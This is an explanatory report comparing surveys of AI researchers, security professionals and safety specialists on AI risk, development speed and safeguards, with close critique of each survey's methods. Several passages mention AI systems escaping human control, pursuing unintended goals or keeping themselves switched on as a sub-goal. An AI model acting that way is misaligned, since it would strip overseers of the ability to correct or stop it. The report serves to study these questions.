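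Some critics suspect that AI Impacts shapes the survey to please its funders. Grace answers that the team has little reason to do so, because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. Much of the money raised for the survey went to respondents, and she says it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing nonresponse bias and then feel obliged to create that same bias. Deliberate distortion is therefore unlikely, but an organisation with ties to the AI safety community may still choose different questions from one that studies, say, employment. AI Impacts publishes its full questionnaire, so readers can judge the choice of questions for themselves.

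The answers also conflict with one another. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, described the 2023 wave as "full of contradictions", and there are several clear examples:

- In 2024 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2042, but put the same chance of every occupation becoming automatable at 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.
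- In 2023, respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50% date for machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away. Those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.
- One version of the 2023 extinction question asked about a human failure to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. The general question, which covers that failure and every other way AI could cause such a disaster, had a median of only 5%.

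Different random groups answered each version, so the differing answers don't come from individual researchers contradicting themselves. The differences show that many respondents don't have settled estimates and that wording strongly affects the numbers they give. Grace says the team includes several versions to find such effects and reports them openly. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates for tasks and occupations differ so much, and caution that AI researchers may lack skill in forecasting.

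Another objection is that people who are not used to thinking in probabilities might write 5% when they mean something closer to one in a million. This could be true of some low answers, but it doesn't explain well why a quarter of respondents chose 25% or more. It also doesn't affect the safety-research question, which didn't ask for probabilities.

Grace does not claim that the estimates are reliable forecasts. She thinks they are useful mainly because people used to say that nobody working in AI worried about it threatening humanity's existence, and thousands of researchers have now said they see at least some risk. Showing this requires much weaker evidence than establishing an exact percentage. Even if every non-respondent thought the risk was zero, hundreds of published researchers in the 2024 wave still put it at 10% or more.

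Outside reviewers have also pointed to a bias in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI experts may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People who choose a career in AI usually expect it to succeed, which could lead them to expect rapid progress, large benefits or both. Unlike nonresponse bias, this bias would remain even if every author on the list replied.

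The survey probably also includes too few people from frontier laboratories, as its authors acknowledge. They invite people who have published in conferences and journals, where the leading companies have been publishing less. An engineer who spent 2023 training an unreleased model and published nothing would not have been invited. Such people might be more worried than other researchers because they see new capabilities first, or less worried because they know about safeguards their employers have not made public.

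## Other surveys of AI researchers

University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. About four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025).

Not everyone who disagreed with "as quickly as possible" wants a slowdown, because researchers who are happy with the present speed would also disagree, and those who want slightly faster progress might. Six months later, AI Impacts offered a range of speeds and found that 34% of its respondents favoured slower progress, which is compatible with UCL's result. UCL's agree-or-disagree format can also bias respondents towards agreeing, so real support for maximum speed may be below 29%.

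### Who answered the UCL survey

To find respondents for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories on arXiv, a site for sharing papers before peer review. The papers had 165,226 authors. The team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and sent two reminders but offered no payment.

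This list is broader than AI Impacts' list of conference authors because it includes scientists in other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI's effects. Of the 4,260 people whose answers the team analysed, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. A quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. The questionnaire was available only in English.

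O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 respondents are 4.3% of the people invited, so nonresponse bias could be at least as large as in AI Impacts' survey. The team also assumes some self-selection, since people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be typical of the field.

### What researchers worry about when nobody gives them a list

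UCL asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote a response. The team first tried topic-modelling software, which groups texts by the words they share, but found it unhelpful and sorted the responses by hand. One researcher drafted 65 categories from a tenth of the responses. After discussion, the team settled on 51, including one for responses that fitted nowhere else, and assigned each response to up to three categories.

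| Category | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Speed | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of answers and ranked 16th among the worries. The average category got about 2.7%, and none reached 11%. These figures depend on how finely the team divided the answers. A single category combining existential risk, alignment and control, superintelligent AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment would have held up to 12% of answers, depending on how many fell into more than one of the five. Worry about what people do with AI would still be well ahead, since nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious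 use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

Some of the category boundaries are debatable too. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus is worried about both malicious use, which describes who causes the harm, and catastrophe, which describes how bad it is. Karanam, the survey's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The paper doesn't report the usual check, in which a second person independently codes some of the answers to see how often the two coders agree.

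Hardly anyone raised the idea that safety is failing to keep pace. One respondent came very close, writing that "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) The coders classed this answer as an unspecified safety fear, a category that made up 1.6% of answers. Another 1.6% mentioned speed, and 4% wrote about regulation, including some who thought there was too much of it. Few researchers, then, gave this belief as their first worry in 2024, but the survey did not ask whether they agreed with it.

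### Why open and prompted questions seem to conflict

AI Impacts asked its respondents for the probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment, and half gave at least 10%. Both surveys could be right, because the same researcher could honestly give both answers.

Ines, a hypothetical speech recognition researcher, answers UCL's question with "fake recordings of politicians" because she remembers the cloned voices that circulated before her country's last election. The coders classify her answer under misinformation. Some months later, AI Impacts asks her how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparable. She has never worked out a figure, but she can't rule it out and colleagues she respects take it seriously, so she enters 10%. She is therefore among both the 97% who did not name existential risk in UCL's survey and the half who see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe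 in AI Impacts' survey.

Ines's answers are consistent partly because of timing. The general version of AI Impacts' question sets no deadline. If she spreads her 10% evenly over 50 years, the chance in any one year is about 0.2%. Fake recordings, by contrast, are already appearing, and she knows how people make them. A calculation of expected harm might still put extinction first because the loss would be so large. But UCL asked what worried her most, and people don't usually worry in proportion to expected harm.

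She may have worried about misinformation before anyone asked but made up the 10% on the spot, and she might have said 5% if the question had been worded slightly differently. AI Impacts' own experiments with wording suggest that many respondents are in this position.

Among AI Impacts' 2024 respondents, 83% thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern and 51% put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, so at least a third must have held both views. Prompted questions let people register many worries at once. In an extreme case, reported in GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), 272 AI risk experts judged that, without further mitigation, 18 of 24 risks were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe (for example, over a million deaths).

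Attention to one kind of AI risk doesn't seem to reduce concern about the other. Political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines describing AI as a catastrophic threat. They became more afraid of such scenarios but stayed more worried about present problems such as bias and job losses, according to SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025). The participants were members of the public, and AI researchers may react differently.

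O'Donovan and colleagues object to AI Impacts' approach because it treats researchers as forecasters and, in their view, hides the uncertainty and diversity in the field. A single median does hide them, but the full set of answers shows wide variation. The UCL team's own conclusions also sometimes go too far. On whether researchers are concerned about an existential threat, Karanam's subtitle reads "Our survey suggests not", but an open question about the single biggest worry can't show that people are unconcerned about what they didn't mention. AI Impacts' figures also can't show that extinction is at the front of many researchers' minds.

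A survey team could settle much of this by asking the same people both questions. The open question would have to come first, because asking about extinction would make respondents think of it.

### How researchers compare with the British public

The UCL team took some of its questions from 2023 surveys of the British public and expected researchers' opinions to be markedly different. But when asked to pick possible negative effects from a list, both groups most often chose the same three: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social interaction.

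The two groups disagreed much more about benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks and 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 57% and 28% of the public. Among the public, 36% did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, while fewer than 1% of researchers held this view.

This may help to explain why most of the public in Britain and the United States say AI is moving too fast, while researchers are divided. Someone who expects large benefits loses more from a delay, even if they have the same worries as everyone else. Luye Bao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. The summary also covers a Pew survey of 1,013 AI experts, who were more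 optimistic than the public but also wanted more regulation, as the public did.

The British comparison is rough because the researchers UCL surveyed came from 92 countries and answered a year later than the public. The team found that the roughly 400 researchers based in Britain didn't differ much from the rest on the main issues. Researchers and the public may also understand the term "artificial intelligence" differently.

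Researchers in companies were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But Karanam reports that similar shares of researchers in universities and industry named existential risk, so the large number of academics in UCL's sample does not fully explain its low figure.

In UCL's survey, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%), and also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This complicates the usual picture of two camps. The worried researchers and those who want speed could be different people within the same group, but taking powerful AI seriously evidently leads some researchers towards caution and others towards speed.

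### Does knowing more about safety research make people more concerned?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined why researchers disagree about these risks. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field carried out the study.

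Field's best-known result is that 78% of respondents (77% in the paper's results section) agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Safety researchers alone don't explain this majority, because even if all of them agreed, about three-quarters of the other respondents would have too. The margin of error is 8 or 9 points.

The statement is only that researchers should be concerned, however, and respondents could agree with it without thinking that catastrophe is likely or that present safety measures are inadequate. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. An engineer could reasonably hold both views, thinking the public debate is exaggerated but regarding attention to rare disasters as part of the job. A clearer sign of support for safety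 work is that only 17% thought it often slows important progress and wastes time.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms from safety research. One was "scalable oversight", ways to supervise AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors. Another was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

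People who knew these terms were more concerned about some dangers. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Familiarity was associated with about 5% of the variation in that belief (the square of the correlation), so two people equally familiar with the term could easily disagree about the risk.

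The link does not appear for the statement that 78% of researchers endorsed, that their field should be concerned. Its correlations with familiarity ranged from −0.06 to 0.09, too close to zero to be meaningful in a sample this small. Researchers who had never heard the vocabulary were about as likely to agree as those who knew it.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it, but the survey gives only limited support for this. People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so concern may lead to familiarity rather than the other way round. The safety researchers also knew the terms best and were by far the least likely to call the risks overstated. In a sample of about a hundred, ten such people can create a modest correlation.

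Field also ran a small experiment within the survey, randomly assigning respondents to read one of four short texts. Three warned of dangers from advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between texts were not statistically significant. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reading a short extract also teaches people much less than studying the subject. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that explaining the arguments to sceptical researchers would change their minds.

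### What researchers would do about speed

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report by a panel of 24 researchers on the future of the field. Two-thirds of respondents were academics and just over half were in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which 23% preferred.

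Like the Axios Harris question on going slowly or quickly, this one seems to have had no middle answer. Almost any engineer, including those trying to build AGI, would want an acceptable balance of risk and benefit. The 77% therefore doesn't measure support for halting AGI research until developers can control the resulting systems, which would mean giving up far more. Many respondents may not have felt much urgency about control, since 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

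The online publication Cybernews ran the most recent survey of researchers, which is also one of the smallest. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, it questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 39.2% thought the development of frontier AI should slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary suspension and 25.5% wanted to keep the present pace. Sandle described the first two groups together as a majority in favour of "slowing or stopping" development, though "stopping" here means a temporary suspension.

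| Survey | Respondents | What it asked | More cautious | Faster | Between or unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCL, June–July 2024 (Tech Brew) | 4,260 | Should AI be developed as quickly as possible? | about 40% no | 29% yes | about 31% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | Which global rate of progress would make you most optimistic? | 34% slower | 34% faster | 29% current speed |
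| Field, published January 2025 | 111 | When should we build AGI? | 49% not soon, or never | 51% soon, or as fast as possible | no such option |
| AAAI, 2025 (O’Donovan and colleagues) | 475 | Acceptable risks and benefits, or direct pursuit of AGI? | 77% | 23% | none |
| Cybernews, October 2026 (Playtech) | 103 | What should happen to the pace of frontier AI? | 55% slow or pause | not reported | 26% keep the pace |

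Cybernews's 55% is 21 points above AI Impacts' 34%, a gap too large for chance alone, but events in the two years between the surveys may not explain it. Playtech's account omits the exact question, how Cybernews found its respondents and how many people declined. If Cybernews used an open link on social media, it would have attracted a different group from a random sample of authors. Cybernews also asked about frontier systems, while AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general, and a researcher might want only a handful of companies to slow down.

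The majority for slowing down or pausing is narrow. The published percentages fit 102 answers, of which 40 were for slowing down and 16 for a pause. If five of those 56 people had chosen neither option, there would have been no majority. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about 10 points, giving a range from 45% to 65%.

Timing may have affected the results too. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* notes that the survey followed the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who spoke of fears that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade. His warning could have changed researchers' minds or made those already worried more eager to answer.

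On other questions, Cybernews's respondents answered much like those in the larger surveys. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more, yet nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Asked for the greatest danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose human misuse, 28.2% structural effects such as concentrated power, and 20.4% AI systems pursuing goals their designers did not intend. Only 4% mentioned alignment and control in UCL's survey, and much of the difference is probably because Cybernews's respondents chose from a short list of answers. At least a fifth of the sample, like Ines, must have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more but named something other than unintended goals as the greatest danger.

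## Surveys of security, foreign-policy and risk professionals

In a 2026 survey of foreign-policy professionals by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, only 5% expected regulators and courts to keep up with AI by 2035. In another survey from the same months, American national security professionals said the government reacts too slowly, but they split almost evenly on whether to put safety or speed first.

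People in these jobs buy AI systems, regulate them, defend against them or negotiate over them, but seldom build them.

### Who took part in the national security survey

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, report a survey of 111 people by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The team sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked respondents to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. Respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries.

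Almost a third of those invited took part, about three times the rate in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. But the institute chose whom to invite, whereas AI Impacts tried to invite everyone on a list of published authors. A larger sample can't correct for how respondents were chosen, although the institute's chief executive and a retired general say in the report's foreword that the sample size was designed to avoid too much bias in either direction. Since 85% of respondents work on AI's risks or opportunities, the sample probably includes too many people who think AI matters a great deal, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge.

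Even so, few surveys reach these professionals. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the report's authors, said her organisation had found them very difficult to reach, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026).

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey and was a partner in the project. Its involvement is a reason to check the wording and the summaries, but some results don't suit its campaign. For example, most respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

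The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, closing just before the break-in at Hugging Face became public. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says the summer's incidents would certainly have influenced the answers.

### How the team arrived at 61%

In the survey's best-known result, 61% put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of AI leadership. Nobody answered that question directly. The team worked out the figure from two separate answers:

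1. Respondents chose a range for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. A quarter (26%) chose 10% or more.
2. They also chose how high a probability of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The limit was below 1% for 35% of respondents and at least 5% for 26%. Another 24% were too uncertain to set one.
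3. The team kept only the 56 people who had given a definite answer to both questions.
4. It compared each person's two ranges. The estimated risk was in a higher range than the limit for 45% (25 people), in the same range for 16% (9 people) and in a lower range for 39% (22 people).

The 61% combines the first two of these groups, but people in the "same range" group may think the risk is acceptable. For example, a former diplomat who puts the risk at 2% and would accept up to 4% counts towards the 61% if both answers fall in a range from 1% to 5%. Only 45% clearly saw more risk than they would accept, so the report is wrong to state in a heading that most experts place the risk above their own threshold.

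The foreword attributes the result to "a majority of respondents", but the 34 people who make up the 61% are 31% of everyone surveyed. The comparison leaves out half of the sample, and some of those who declined to name a limit may be just as worried. Even if the 56 people compared were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 13 points.

A respondent whose estimate exceeds the limit might still want the United States to lead, because the first question covers catastrophes caused by anyone's AI, including a rival country's. For example, an official might put the total risk at 10%, think it would still be 8% if the United States stopped competing, and be willing to accept 5 more percentage points of risk for the sake of leadership. That official would think competing is worthwhile because it adds only 2 points, but the team's method would count the official as over the limit.

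Respondents' median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. The institute's press release also misreports this result, saying that 33% of respondents expected it to happen. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili called respondents "very confident" that it would happen, as quoted by Mauro, although at least half of them had put the chance at 33% or less.

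### Confidence in safeguards and in government

The Institute for Security and Technology also says in its press release that respondents "were not confident in current or proposed measures" to constrain AI, citing the 61% and two written comments. Respondents viewed proposed measures much more favourably when they rated ways of reducing catastrophic risk on a five-point scale. For effectiveness, 74% gave testing and evaluating models one of the top two ratings, and 69% gave technical safeguards one. A summary elsewhere in the report gives slightly higher figures. International coordination was rated lowest, with 44% in the top two.

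Several respondents held roughly the view that testing works but the government does too little of it. They wrote that the government has no independent capacity to test AI systems and must take companies' claims on trust, so their doubts seem to be more about institutions than about methods.

When asked for the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% of respondents chose speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. In answer to a question about the national security community's understanding of AI, one respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Both questions assumed that gaps exist, so the answers don't show how many people would have raised the problem unprompted. One respondent, however, complained that leaders had focused too much on risk.

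The 42 people who answered the survey's cybersecurity section also rated their confidence that operators could regain control of an AI system that had gone beyond its intended scope in cyberspace. None were highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. Nearly half (48%) said it depended entirely on implementation.

Of all respondents, 38% chose a balance between safety and speed, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. The foreword describes this as a tilt towards caution, but safety led by only about three people. The public looks far more cautious, with 77% choosing to go slowly in the Axios Harris poll, but that poll had no middle option. If the security professionals who chose "balanced" had had to pick a side and split like the others, about 52% of all respondents would have chosen safety.

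Security professionals who fear AI don't always favour slower development. Their most common worry was that adversaries would misuse AI, for instance to make biological or cyber weapons, and 72% ranked this among the top three threats. Someone with that worry may want strict safeguards, faster American development as a defence, or both.

### Whether institutions will keep up

For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, CFR emailed a survey to its own members and those of the Council of Councils, a network of foreign-policy institutes around the world. It received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Among those who gave their details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. More considered themselves familiar with international relations (73%) than with technical developments in AI (39%).

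CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* questionnaire asked how well domestic institutions "in different countries", such as regulators, courts and civic infrastructure, will have kept pace with AI capabilities by 2035. The five possible answers ran from "badly lagging" to "broadly keeping pace". About 240 people completed the third section, which included this question, so the 5% who expected institutions to keep pace were about a dozen people. The other 95% include anyone who chose the middle answer, "neither lagging nor keeping pace".

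Brandt and Segal write that only 5% believed institutions "were keeping pace", but the question called for a forecast for 2035. It also wasn't specifically about safety. In a follow-up, respondents were asked where lagging institutions were most likely to cause instability, and the listed answers were democratic backsliding, courts unable to handle AI-related harms, AI companies gaining control over their regulators, and job losses. None was about systems that escape human control. Many respondents may have been thinking of unemployment law or disinformation when they said institutions would lag.

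More than 80% of respondents also expected international governance of AI to be closer to fragmented than to coherent in 2035. They answered on a slider that ran from each major country having its own competing framework to all of them following common rules with enforcement. The median answer was 29, on a scale where 100 means fully coherent. The answers show how much agreement respondents expect between countries but don't measure how much protection they expect, since two countries could each have strict but incompatible safety laws.

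More than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report this as experts calling an accident "the most likely trigger for change". But CFR asked respondents how much each of several events would shift their forecasts if it happened, not which event was most likely to bring change. More than 70% also thought a binding treaty would make governance more coherent.

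### Expert judgment in repeated rounds

The Delphi method collects expert opinion over several rounds. Participants answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the rest. Sharing reasons helps separate misunderstandings from real disagreements. For example, an expert who rated a risk as minor because she misread its definition may correct her rating after reading another participant's comment. Disagreements that remain in the last round are therefore probably real. However, people may move towards the majority just because they can see it, so the final answers aren't independent.

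*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries over three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed every round. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The team could trace 163 of the 272 to 826 invitations. The other 109 came through a public sign-up form or professional networks, which may have attracted people who were already worried.

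Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Participants did this for two scenarios, one in which companies and governments continue their existing practices and one in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

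These five risks had the highest average severity under existing practices:

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, existing practices | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic efforts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
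| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The severity scores are so close that the order within the table means little. "Competitive dynamics" is a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems, and it is one of the main explanations for safety falling behind. The experts rated it among the most severe risks, but thought affordable measures could more than halve its chance of causing a catastrophe.

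Expected severity was lower with pragmatic efforts for all 24 risks in the study. If practical measures would reduce the danger, existing practices leave useful work undone, which supports the claim that current safeguards are inadequate. But the second scenario made this result likely by telling participants that companies and governments were making additional efforts. Each participant could imagine different measures, and the team did not ask which ones would work.

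Participants also rated how responsible different groups were for addressing each risk. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, had median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. AI users and the wider public were rated the most vulnerable but much less responsible. Saeri and colleagues argue that voluntary action by developers won't be enough, because a company that slows down to invest in safety bears the cost while society as a whole gets the benefit. The ratings alone don't show whether developers are failing in their responsibilities, and they combine who is able to act, who ought to act and who contributes to the harm.

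### How the professionals compare with the public and AI researchers

The professionals are no more confident in government than the public is. The 5% in CFR's forecast about institutions matches the share of American adults who told Pew they had at least quite a bit of confidence in federal regulation of AI. The questions differ, but the match suggests that the public's doubts don't come mainly from not knowing how government works, since the professionals should know more about that.

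Some of the security professionals were also describing problems in their own workplaces, which few members of the public or academic researchers could report from experience. Slow, outdated procurement came up in about a quarter of the written answers on what holds back the military's use of AI, and many respondents mentioned a shortage of technical expertise in government.

These professionals have no such advantage in estimating the chance of a catastrophe. A quarter of the security professionals put the chance of 10 million deaths by 2050 at 10% or more. About half of AI Impacts' respondents gave estimates that high, but for extinction or permanent disempowerment. The Delphi panel's estimates aren't comparable with either, because its definition of a catastrophe includes a loss of $100 billion with no deaths.

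The three surveys report that institutions or existing practices fall short, but all relied on people willing to spend time answering questions about AI. Two of them also overlap, because Tkeshelashvili is a listed author of the Delphi study, and many of that study's authors served on its panel.

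## What laboratory staff and safety specialists say

Some employees of frontier laboratories believe that safety is falling behind, but nobody has shown what share of them do. The main public evidence comes from interviews, a survey of safety specialists at an invitation-only event, resignations, social media posts and anonymous remarks to journalists. None of it comes from a representative survey of laboratory staff.

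Outsiders would struggle to survey a representative sample of a company's staff because they have no complete list of employees. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who want to raise concerns, has surveyed employees of frontier developers, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. But that survey was about the barriers whistleblowers face, not whether safety is keeping pace.

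Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, has published interviews with 12 current and former laboratory employees, who it says are not representative. The interviews are useful for understanding people's reasons in detail, but 12 people are too few to show how common a view is. Even if Palisade had chosen them at random and nine had agreed on something, the share of all staff who agreed could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

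### Interviews with 25 researchers

Severin Field, who had earlier surveyed 111 researchers about catastrophic risk, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that build better AI systems. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI development as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*).

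The team looked for people already interested in the subject. It found seven participants by searching for papers using phrases such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on related topics, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. It tried to include sceptics, partly by asking participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. Of the 182 people invited, 14% took part. The figure of 20 out of 25 therefore doesn't show that most AI researchers would rank automation among their top worries.

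Participants gave several reasons for concern:

| Concern about automated AI research | Interviews in which it came up |
| --- | --- |
| It makes other AI risks worse | 18 |
| AI develops faster than people can understand or control it | 17 |
| One company, country or group gains too much power | 6 |
| People lose their jobs or their relevance | 6 |
| Competition pushes companies to use it too quickly | 3 |

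The second concern is very close to the belief that safety is not keeping pace. It includes the fear that laws, institutions and technical safeguards will lag behind. But the interview guide may have encouraged this concern. A question about an "intelligence explosion", defined in terms of AI capabilities growing "beyond our comprehension", comes before the questions about risk. Participants who had just discussed that idea were more likely to mention a loss of understanding.

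Field alone sorted the concerns into these categories, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed. For the paper's charts, the team used Anthropic's model Claude to classify participants' positions from the transcripts.

Participants who shared the concern often disagreed about what to do. They were split on whether governments or developers should set red lines, which trigger a strong response when a system crosses them. One laboratory researcher thought it would be "a nightmare" to verify that companies were complying. Another said a threshold chosen now might block progress that turned out to be harmless. Almost all favoured greater transparency, and suggestions included mandatory reports on how far a company had automated its research.

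### Why laboratory and academic researchers disagreed

Most researchers at frontier companies saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Most participants who had little concern about the risks of such automation were academics.

Participants offered three explanations for the divide. A former laboratory employee said that people inside the companies had watched rapid progress disprove one sceptical argument after another. Another explanation was that people who strongly believe in AI's potential often leave universities to join laboratories. The more sceptical participants said that companies answer to investors and so have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do.

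Academics also face pressure. A PhD student said that people who raise the subject at universities risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company leaders, by contrast, encourage staff to discuss it. Academics might therefore understate their worries and laboratory staff their doubts, which would make the two groups' views look further apart than they are.

The interviews can't show how much each explanation contributes. They included seven current laboratory employees, so each person makes up 14% of that group. One of the seven didn't fit the pattern and expected gradual change that people could observe as it happened.

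In 17 interviews, researchers predicted that AI would start by helping programmers and eventually do research on its own. Part of this has since happened, by Anthropic's account. Business Standard reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and the company's engineers were producing about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. This supports the forecast about capabilities, but not necessarily the fear that people will lose control, and fully autonomous self-improvement has not happened.

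### Safety specialists at the Summit on Existential Security

Safety specialists are more pessimistic than AI researchers in general, but the most detailed recent survey of them gives only limited support to the idea that technical safety research needs more resources. The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees in February and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

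Summit respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median for a similar outcome was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable because AI Impacts asked only about disasters caused by AI, while the Summit question covered any cause. One Summit respondent was thinking partly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

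Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. Some wouldn't apply the term to a future in which AI systems were in charge but human values survived. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, even among people who work on these risks full time.

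The median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of being able, by 2033, to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected this sooner tended to think catastrophe more likely, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.25).

The organisers asked which fields most needed significantly more resources and allowed up to three choices. Only 15% of respondents chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14 fields. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. In AI Impacts' survey, 72% of researchers wanted safety research prioritised more, but they rated it alone, so they could support it without giving up anything else. Summit respondents may also want more technical research but think the other fields are further behind.

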